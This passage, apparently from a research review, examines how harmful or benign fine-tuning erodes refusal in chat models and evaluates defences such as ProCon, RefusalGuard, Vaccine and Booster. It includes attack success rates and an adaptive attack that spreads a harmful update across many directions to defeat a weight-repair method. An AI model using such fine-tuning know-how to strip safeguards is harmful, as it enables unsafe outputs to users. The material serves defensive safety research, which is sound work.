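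The signal lost above layer 19 may have been rotated rather than erased. Tian and colleagues found that, in other models, newly fitted probes could still separate harmful from benign requests in the late layers after harmful fine-tuning. A fixed refusal circuit that reads the old direction could fail whether the signal was rotated or erased.

#### Starting and completing a refusal

Both attacks changed the first word of the answer mainly by promoting compliant openings, and the last layer's MLP contributed most to the change. The harmful attack also suppressed refusal words through MLPs in roughly layers 18 to 23, but identity shifting hardly did this. Under both attacks, the boost to compliance overwhelmed the refusal signals from lower layers. Guo and colleagues observed a similar competition between compliance and refusal after benign fine-tuning.

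The last MLP's large contribution does not prove that its weights caused the change, because the method measures only the MLP's output, and an unchanged MLP produces a different output when it receives a different input.

The attacks also made the models worse at completing refusals. When Leong and colleagues forced answers to begin with up to 50 tokens of a genuine refusal, the attacked models still produced unsafe answers about half as often as they did without a prefix. The identity-shifting attack generally did more damage at this stage. A patch that corrects only the first token could therefore restore an apology without preventing the harmful text that follows.

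Results differed after benign fine-tuning. A short apology stopped over 96% of the previously successful attacks in the Llama version with more safety training, but only 59% in the version with less. Harmful fine-tuning may damage the ability to finish a refusal more than benign fine-tuning does, but the studies used different models, prompts and judges.

### Where the patching studies agree

The studies agree that information about harmfulness or refusal remains in the middle of the network after the model has stopped refusing. They also agree that changes near the output can block refusal. The disagreement is about whether those late changes are the usual cause, and the patching experiments differ in almost every relevant respect:

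| | Lee and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Six standard chat models | Llama with extra refusal training |
| Fine-tuning data | Up to 100 harmful examples | 100 benign examples |
| Trained weights | LoRA adapters | All weights |
| Patched positions | Whole prompt and each new token | The position that produces the first token |
| Score | Refusals in the written answer | Refusal margin for the first token |

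When Lee and colleagues patched hidden states from the original model into unrestricted Llama fine-tunes at layer 15, most refusals returned, even though the last layer still had its fine-tuning changes. Damage to the last layer therefore cannot be the main cause of the lost refusals in these models. Guo and colleagues' result is compatible with the same process, because a final-layer patch would restore the margin whether the damage began at layer 15 or layer 31.

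Benign data alone probably does not explain the difference. In Li and colleagues' freezing experiments on Llama-3 8B, most of the damage from benign data depended on changes in the middle layers.

The starting model could matter more. Training on 10,000 explicit refusals may strengthen a route near the output that produces standard refusal phrases, and later fine-tuning could disrupt that route. The benign fine-tuning also lowered this model's MMLU score from 63.1 to 47.2, so it caused broad damage that may have affected many layers.

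Patching every position and every generated token in the same benign fine-tunes would distinguish between these explanations. Drift would be the main problem if original states from the middle of the network restored refusal while the last layers kept their changes. If refusal returned only after a patch at the last layer, Guo and colleagues would be right about where the damage arose.

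## Limiting activation change during fine-tuning

State patching replaces a model's activations after fine-tuning has finished. If the drift explanation is correct, a model should also keep refusing when fine-tuning teaches it a new task without moving its activations along the refusal direction.

Researchers have tested limiting activation change by adding a penalty on it to the fine-tuning loss. Others let activations drift during fine-tuning but train the model beforehand to refuse despite the drift.

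### A penalty on the projection

Du, Fan and colleagues, who had watched the refusal direction turn during benign fine-tuning, designed a method called ProCon (short for projection constraint) to find out whether this turning causes the loss of refusal. They first run the original model on each training example. At every layer $l$ and every answer token $j$, they record how far the activation extends along the original refusal direction, $z_0 = \hat{r}_0 \cdot x$. During training, they compute the same projection $z_t$ in the current model and penalize the difference:

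$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_l \sum_j \big|z_t^{(l)}(j) - z_0^{(l)}(j)\big|\Big]$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.2 throughout training, the models generally learned the task as well as before and lost somewhat less refusal. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 or 2 protected refusal better but reduced task gains.

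Because the direction turns fastest at the start of training, the researchers also tried a strong penalty only at the beginning. They trained with $\alpha$ at 1 or 2 for about four epochs in the Llama models and sixteen in Qwen2, then ran the usual ten epochs with no penalty. In further runs, they added 1,000 safety examples to the training data, which roughly halved the number of penalized epochs needed.

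The table gives the average attack success rate over their six sets of harmful prompts, followed by accuracy on 500 reasoning problems. The training data were the reasoning problems and Alpaca dialogues used in their drift measurements.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.1% / 41.6% | 5.7% / 73.6% | 18.9% / 63.4% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 61.2% / 66.0% | 71.3% / 76.6% | 69.1% / 75.0% |
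| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% / 66.2% | 62.7% / 76.4% | 36.3% / 74.8% |
| Strong penalty early | 20.5% / 66.4% | 37.9% / 77.0% | 33.5% / 75.6% |
| Safety examples, no penalty | 35.3% / 66.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Safety examples, light penalty | 17.0% / 66.8% | 12.5% / 76.8% | 21.2% / 75.8% |
| Safety examples, strong penalty early | 12.9% / 67.0% | 9.2% / 76.2% | 17.6% / 76.0% |

The light penalty roughly halved attack success in Llama 2 and Qwen2 without any safety data, but it did little for Llama 3. The early penalty helped all three models, though in Llama 3 the benefit varied widely between sets of prompts. On the five-point scale, the harmfulness of Llama 3's answers fell from 4.76 to 1.01 on SAP30, a set of hand-designed jailbreak prompts, and from 2.64 to 1.13 on plain AdvBench requests. Both final scores are close to the original model's. On prompts from PAIR, a program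 that writes jailbreaks automatically, harmfulness was 3.38 without the penalty and 3.50 with it.

The safety examples complicate the comparison because they also teach refusal directly. Only Llama 2 has a run with safety examples and no penalty. Adding the early penalty to that setup reduced attack success from 35.3% to 12.9%, so the penalty had a substantial effect of its own. In Llama 3 with the light penalty, attack success was 62.7% without safety examples and 12.5% with them, and the examples alone might account for most of that difference.

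#### Did the penalty stop the direction from turning?

ProCon penalizes activation drift, while the researchers' main measure of success inside the model was refusal-direction drift. Limiting activation drift along the old direction does not automatically limit refusal-direction drift. Suppose that the penalty worked perfectly at the last template token, for harmful and harmless prompts alike. The new difference in means $r_t$ would then extend exactly as far along $\hat{r}_0$ as the old one did, and the cosine between them would be

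$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|r_0\|}{\|r_t\|}.$$

The direction could still turn if $r_t$ gained a component perpendicular to $r_0$. In practice, ProCon kept the cosine between $r_t$ and $r_0$ closer to 1, especially in deep layers, and the version with safety examples and an early penalty kept it closest. This fits the drift explanation, but a model that still refuses will also tend to keep its original activations near the output, regardless of what preserved the refusal.

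The early penalty's effect is more puzzling because much of the protection lasted through ten unrestrained epochs, whereas Springer and colleagues' theory predicts that restraining only the start of training gives temporary protection. The protection might still have faded with longer training. Du, Fan and colleagues note that the penalized epochs barely improve task performance, so the models learn most of the task afterwards, when nothing restrains their activations. Keeping a weak penalty of 0.001 or 0.01 during those later epochs changed attack success by only about three percentage points, and sometimes increased it.

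The researchers also compared a penalty at every layer with a penalty at the last layer alone. In Llama 2, the last-layer penalty reduced attack success from 61.2% to 48.3%, and the penalty at every layer reduced it to 28.8%. The ranking was the same in the other two models. The researchers conclude that refusal forms gradually over many layers. But the penalty is a sum over layers, so at a given $\alpha$, penalizing every layer also restrains training more strongly.

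### A penalty on hidden-state edits

In ProCon, the trained adapters change the attention matrices, so the penalty might preserve refusal by protecting those weights. *RefusalGuard* avoids this ambiguity because it builds on ReFT, which edits hidden states and not weights. The method extracts a refusal cone from the original model at each edited layer and penalizes the part of each edit that lies in the subspace spanned by the cone:

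$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{l}\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{|P_l|}\sum_{p \in P_l}\Big\|B_0B_0^{\top}\big(\tilde{h}_p^{(l)} - h_p^{(l)}\big)\Big\|^2\right]$$

$B_0$ holds the basis vectors of the refusal subspace at layer $l$, $P_l$ is the set of edited positions, and $h$ and $\tilde{h}$ are the activations before and after the edit. The penalty is zero for edits orthogonal to the subspace.

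ProCon compares each activation with the original model's, so it penalizes drift from any earlier layer. *RefusalGuard* instead compares each activation with its value just before the local edit. An edit at layer 8 could therefore go unpenalized even if the unchanged layers after it turn it into movement inside the refusal subspace at layer 12.

The main experiment fine-tuned models on ten harmful examples and compared the method with LoRA:

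| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | Llama-3.1-8B, *RefusalGuard* | Gemma 2 9B, LoRA | Gemma 2 9B, *RefusalGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AdvBench | 70.5% | 0.9% | 69.0% | 1.3% |
| Attack success, DirectHarm4 | 69.0% | 2.0% | 67.5% | 2.9% |
| Attack success, JailbreakBench | 75.0% | 1.8% | 74.0% | 3.0% |
| Accuracy, GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.0% | 67.0% | 70.5% | 60.4% |
| Accuracy, OpenOrca (instructions) | 82.5% | 76.0% | 78.2% | 72.0% |
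| Accuracy, ARC (reasoning) | 70.5% | 64.0% | 66.2% | 60.0% |

The attack success rates look excellent, but they are hard to reconcile with the paper's other safety scores. The protected Llama refused 98 to 99% of harmful prompts, yet 21 to 33% of its answers received the highest or nearly highest harmfulness rating. A genuine refusal should not receive such a rating. Either one of the scores is wrong, or the harmfulness rating reflects something other than the answer, such as the request.

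Comparing *RefusalGuard* with LoRA also changes two things at once, the training method and the penalty. A separate experiment on Llama isolates the penalty by varying $\lambda$ while keeping the ReFT edits:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Cone drift | Attack success | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain ReFT) | 0.31 | 41% | 0.781 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 27% | 0.779 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 17% | 0.776 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 12% | 0.772 |
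| 0.2 | 0.08 | 9% | 0.764 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 7% | 0.749 |

At the largest penalty weight, attack success returned to the original model's 7%. The model's own weights are unchanged in every row, so the penalty must have worked by changing the edits rather than by protecting the weights of the refusal circuitry. This supports the drift explanation more directly than ProCon does, although some of the edits the penalty restrained may have acted near the output, after the circuitry had produced a refusal.

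Plain ReFT had an attack success rate of 41%, compared with about 70% for LoRA, so the penalty probably accounts for only part of the gap in the main comparison. The two experiments may also use different tests, since the main one had rates below the original model's 7%.

Benign fine-tuning produced a similar pattern in Llama. The ranges cover the three sets of harmful prompts:

| Training data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, *RefusalGuard* | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, *RefusalGuard* |
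|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34–39% | 4–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 33–38% | 4–5% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| OpenOrca | 35–40% | 5–6% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

These runs have no version with plain ReFT, so they do not show how much of the protection came from the penalty.

### Training a model to tolerate drift

A developer who releases a model or offers fine-tuning as a service may not control the loss used in later training. *Vaccine*, the 2024 study that introduced the term "harmful embedding drift", therefore changes the safety training before fine-tuning. The method teaches the model to refuse even when its attention outputs, where the researchers had measured the drift, are disturbed.

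If $h_l$ is the output of the attention module at layer $l$, the objective has the form

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta_l\| \le \rho} L\big(x;\theta,\,h_l + \delta_l\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals and $\rho$ limits the size of the disturbance $\delta_l$. Finding the worst disturbance exactly would take too long, so the method approximates it. For a small $\delta_l$, the loss rises by about $g_l \cdot \delta_l$, where $g_l$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_l$. The worst choice is then

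$$\delta_l = \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}.$$

Each training step computes these disturbances, runs the model again with them added, and updates the weights so that the model still refuses.

For a linear reader, a disturbance of length $\rho$ can lower the refusal score by at most $\rho\|w\|$. Training can counter this by raising the scores of harmful prompts further above the threshold. In the uniform-shift example, harmful scores averaged 3, and a shift of −4 made the reader miss 84% of harmful prompts. If safety training had first raised the average to 7, the same shift would make it miss only 0.1%. This protection is limited because later fine-tuning can move activations further than $\rho$.

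A successful result would not by itself confirm the reasoning behind *Vaccine*, because the later fine-tuning might also cause less drift in a model trained this way. Adding equally large disturbances to the activations of models with and without this training would show whether it increases tolerance to drift, apart from any reduction in the drift itself.

#### Combining activation and weight disturbances

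Booster, a related method, disturbs the weights. It simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model so that such a step achieves little. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined it with *Vaccine*. On a batch of harmful examples, the combined method computes the gradient $g_h$ at the current weights $\theta$, takes a trial step, and computes the gradient $\tilde{g}_h$ at the new weights:

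$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta - \epsilon\,\frac{g_h}{\|g_h\|}, \qquad g_{\text{final}} = g_s + \lambda\,(g_h - \tilde{g}_h).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the length of the trial step, and $g_s$ is the gradient from *Vaccine*'s disturbed safety training. The method then restores the old weights and updates them with $g_{\text{final}}$. The added term reduces how much the trial step lowers the loss on harmful examples. Each update takes about as much computation as four ordinary ones, but the later fine-tuning takes no extra computation.

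Akram and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B this way, then fine-tuned it on data that included harmful examples. The combined method scored lowest for harmful content (0.315 on OpenAI's moderation tool), while Booster alone kept the highest refusal rate (50%). Stronger activation disturbances reduced harmful content fairly consistently. The strength of the Booster term had a weaker, uneven effect on refusal.

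Akram and colleagues suggest that activation disturbances mainly make the content safer and the Booster term mainly preserves explicit refusals. Lee and colleagues' freezing experiments also produced many safe answers that contained no refusal phrase, so safety and explicit refusal can plausibly vary separately. But Akram and colleagues tested only ten prompts, with one training run per setting, and they present the trade-off as an observed pattern. With ten prompts, a refusal rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 81%.

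### Direction or size?

A penalty on movement along the refusal direction may also make the whole update smaller. If a smaller update is enough to preserve refusal, we can learn little about that direction from the penalty's success.

Lee and colleagues ran a control for this problem, though for a method that edits weights after training. They began with LoRA fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples. For each adapted weight matrix, they took the difference $V$ between the chat model's weights and the base model's, and multiplied the fine-tuning update $D$ by

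$$C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\sigma_1(V)^2},$$

where $\sigma_1(V)$ is the largest singular value of $V$. This keeps the parts of the update that lie along the directions in which the chat model differs most from the base model, and shrinks the rest. They call it a projection, although it scales directions by different amounts instead of simply keeping or deleting them.

The projection left only 8 to 17% of the update's length. For the magnitude-matched control, they shrank each original update to the same length without changing its direction:

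$$D' = \frac{\|CD\|}{\|D\|}\,D.$$

They also projected the updates onto random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. The table gives the share of harmful AdvBench prompts refused, with ranges across three training runs.

| Repair | Length left | Adapters on attention and MLP | Adapters on attention only | Spread-out update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Projection | 8–17% | 0.88–0.96 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.94–0.98 |
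| Equal shrinkage | 8–17% | 0.48–0.78 | 0.28–0.70 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Random subspace | 42–46% | 0.02–0.36 | 0.02–0.22 | 0.44–0.78 |

On the ordinary fine-tunes in the two middle columns, the projection restored more refusal than shrinking the update by the same amount did, so the direction of the update mattered. But in the first of these columns, shrinkage alone restored half or more of the refusals. Without this control, all of them would have been attributed to the projection. The random subspaces are a less useful comparison because they left much more of the update in place.

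The last column shows results for an attacker who knew about a related repair, which removes the two largest components of each update. The attacker added a training penalty that spread the update over many directions, and the projection then worked no better than shrinkage. The spread-out update was about 37% as long as one from ordinary training, yet it removed refusal just as completely. Capping the size of an update therefore does not guarantee that refusal will survive, unless the cap is very tight.

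This applies to ProCon and *RefusalGuard* only by analogy, because they constrain activations during training. Neither study includes a comparable control. ProCon's task results give some reason to think that its penalty did more than slow learning. In Llama 2, the light penalty more than halved attack success while accuracy still rose by nearly 25 percentage points. The Llama 3 results are a much weaker check because standard fine-tuning improved accuracy by only 3 points.

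Even the Llama 2 result does not rule out a size effect. Du, Fan and colleagues found that training beyond ten epochs damaged safety further without improving task performance, so some of the change during fine-tuning may not help with the task. A lower learning rate or fewer epochs might also prevent that change. SWAT, which shifts early learning onto modules where changes do less damage to safety, had a lower attack success rate on Llama 3 than ProCon's early penalty (31.4% versus 37.9%), without penalizing activations. ProCon did better on Llama 2 and Qwen2.

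Two controls would largely settle whether ProCon's protection depends on the refusal direction. One would limit the total weight change to the same size as in a ProCon run, without using the refusal direction. The other would apply ProCon's penalty along a random direction in each layer. If refusal survived equally well under either control, the refusal direction would not explain the protection.

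### Harmful prompts missing from the penalty

Both penalties measure activations only on the fine-tuning data. If those data are benign, the penalties miss the activations on harmful prompts, which are the ones that need to be preserved. ProCon also applies only to answer tokens, but whether the model refuses is largely determined at the template tokens before the answer.

A shift that all prompts share can still be measured on benign data. In the uniform-shift example, every score falls by 4, so a penalty on benign prompts would capture the full change. The light penalty worked in Llama 2 and Qwen2 without safety examples, which suggests that benign and harmful prompts share some of their drift in these models.

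The penalty can miss drift that depends on the prompt. Suppose fine-tuning lowers an activation's projection by 0.8 times its component along some direction $u$, and this component is about 0.1 on typical benign prompts and 5 on harmful ones. The projection then falls by 0.08 on benign prompts, which barely raises the penalty, and by 4 on harmful prompts, as much as in the uniform-shift example.

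*RefusalGuard* partly addresses this problem. A ReFT edit always has the form $R^{\top}u(h)$, so it can move an activation only in directions spanned by the rows of $R$. If training makes those rows perpendicular to the refusal subspace, then $B_0B_0^{\top}R^{\top} = 0$ and the edit stays out of the subspace on every prompt, including harmful ones absent from training. But training can also lower the penalty by making $u(h)$ small only on benign prompts, in which case the edit could still enter the subspace on harmful ones.

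Including harmful prompts in the training data is not enough if their answers comply. Du, Fan and colleagues added 100 such examples to Llama 2's training data. The average attack success rate was 67.1% without ProCon, 56.0% with the light penalty and 39.8% with the early one. On plain AdvBench requests, the light penalty did not reduce the harmfulness of the answers, which was 3.58 with it and 3.42 without. On the 100 training examples, the ordinary loss rewarded compliance while the penalty discouraged changes in the projection. Adding the 1,000 safety examples and the early penalty reduced attack success to 15.2%, compared with 46.4% for the safety examples alone.

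### The cost to the new task

In the benign runs, ProCon's task accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of standard fine-tuning. With 500 test problems, the standard error of each accuracy is about two points, so a small loss could go unnoticed. The early penalty also added sixteen epochs to Qwen2's training, for a total of 26 instead of ten. Freezing the safety layers, by comparison, lowered Llama 2's accuracy by about six points on the same data and left attack success at 47.4%.

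With *RefusalGuard*, Llama scored about two points lower after benign fine-tuning, and Gemma 2 2B scored nearly four points lower on GSM8K. The losses of six to ten points in the main experiment are harder to interpret, because ten harmful examples do not teach mathematics or reasoning, so those scores mostly reflect abilities the models already had. Changing only the penalty weight lowered the task score by about one point at $\lambda = 0.1$ and three at 0.5, so much of the gap to LoRA may come from using ReFT edits rather than the penalty.

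The apparent loss of task performance can also depend on the metric. Lee and colleagues trained nine adapters on mixtures of ordinary and harmful examples, then repaired them by removing the largest components of each update until refusal recovered to at least 80% of its original level. The repaired models kept 98% of the improvement in the probability they gave to reference answers, but only 28% of the improvement in ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording of a model's own answers matches the references.
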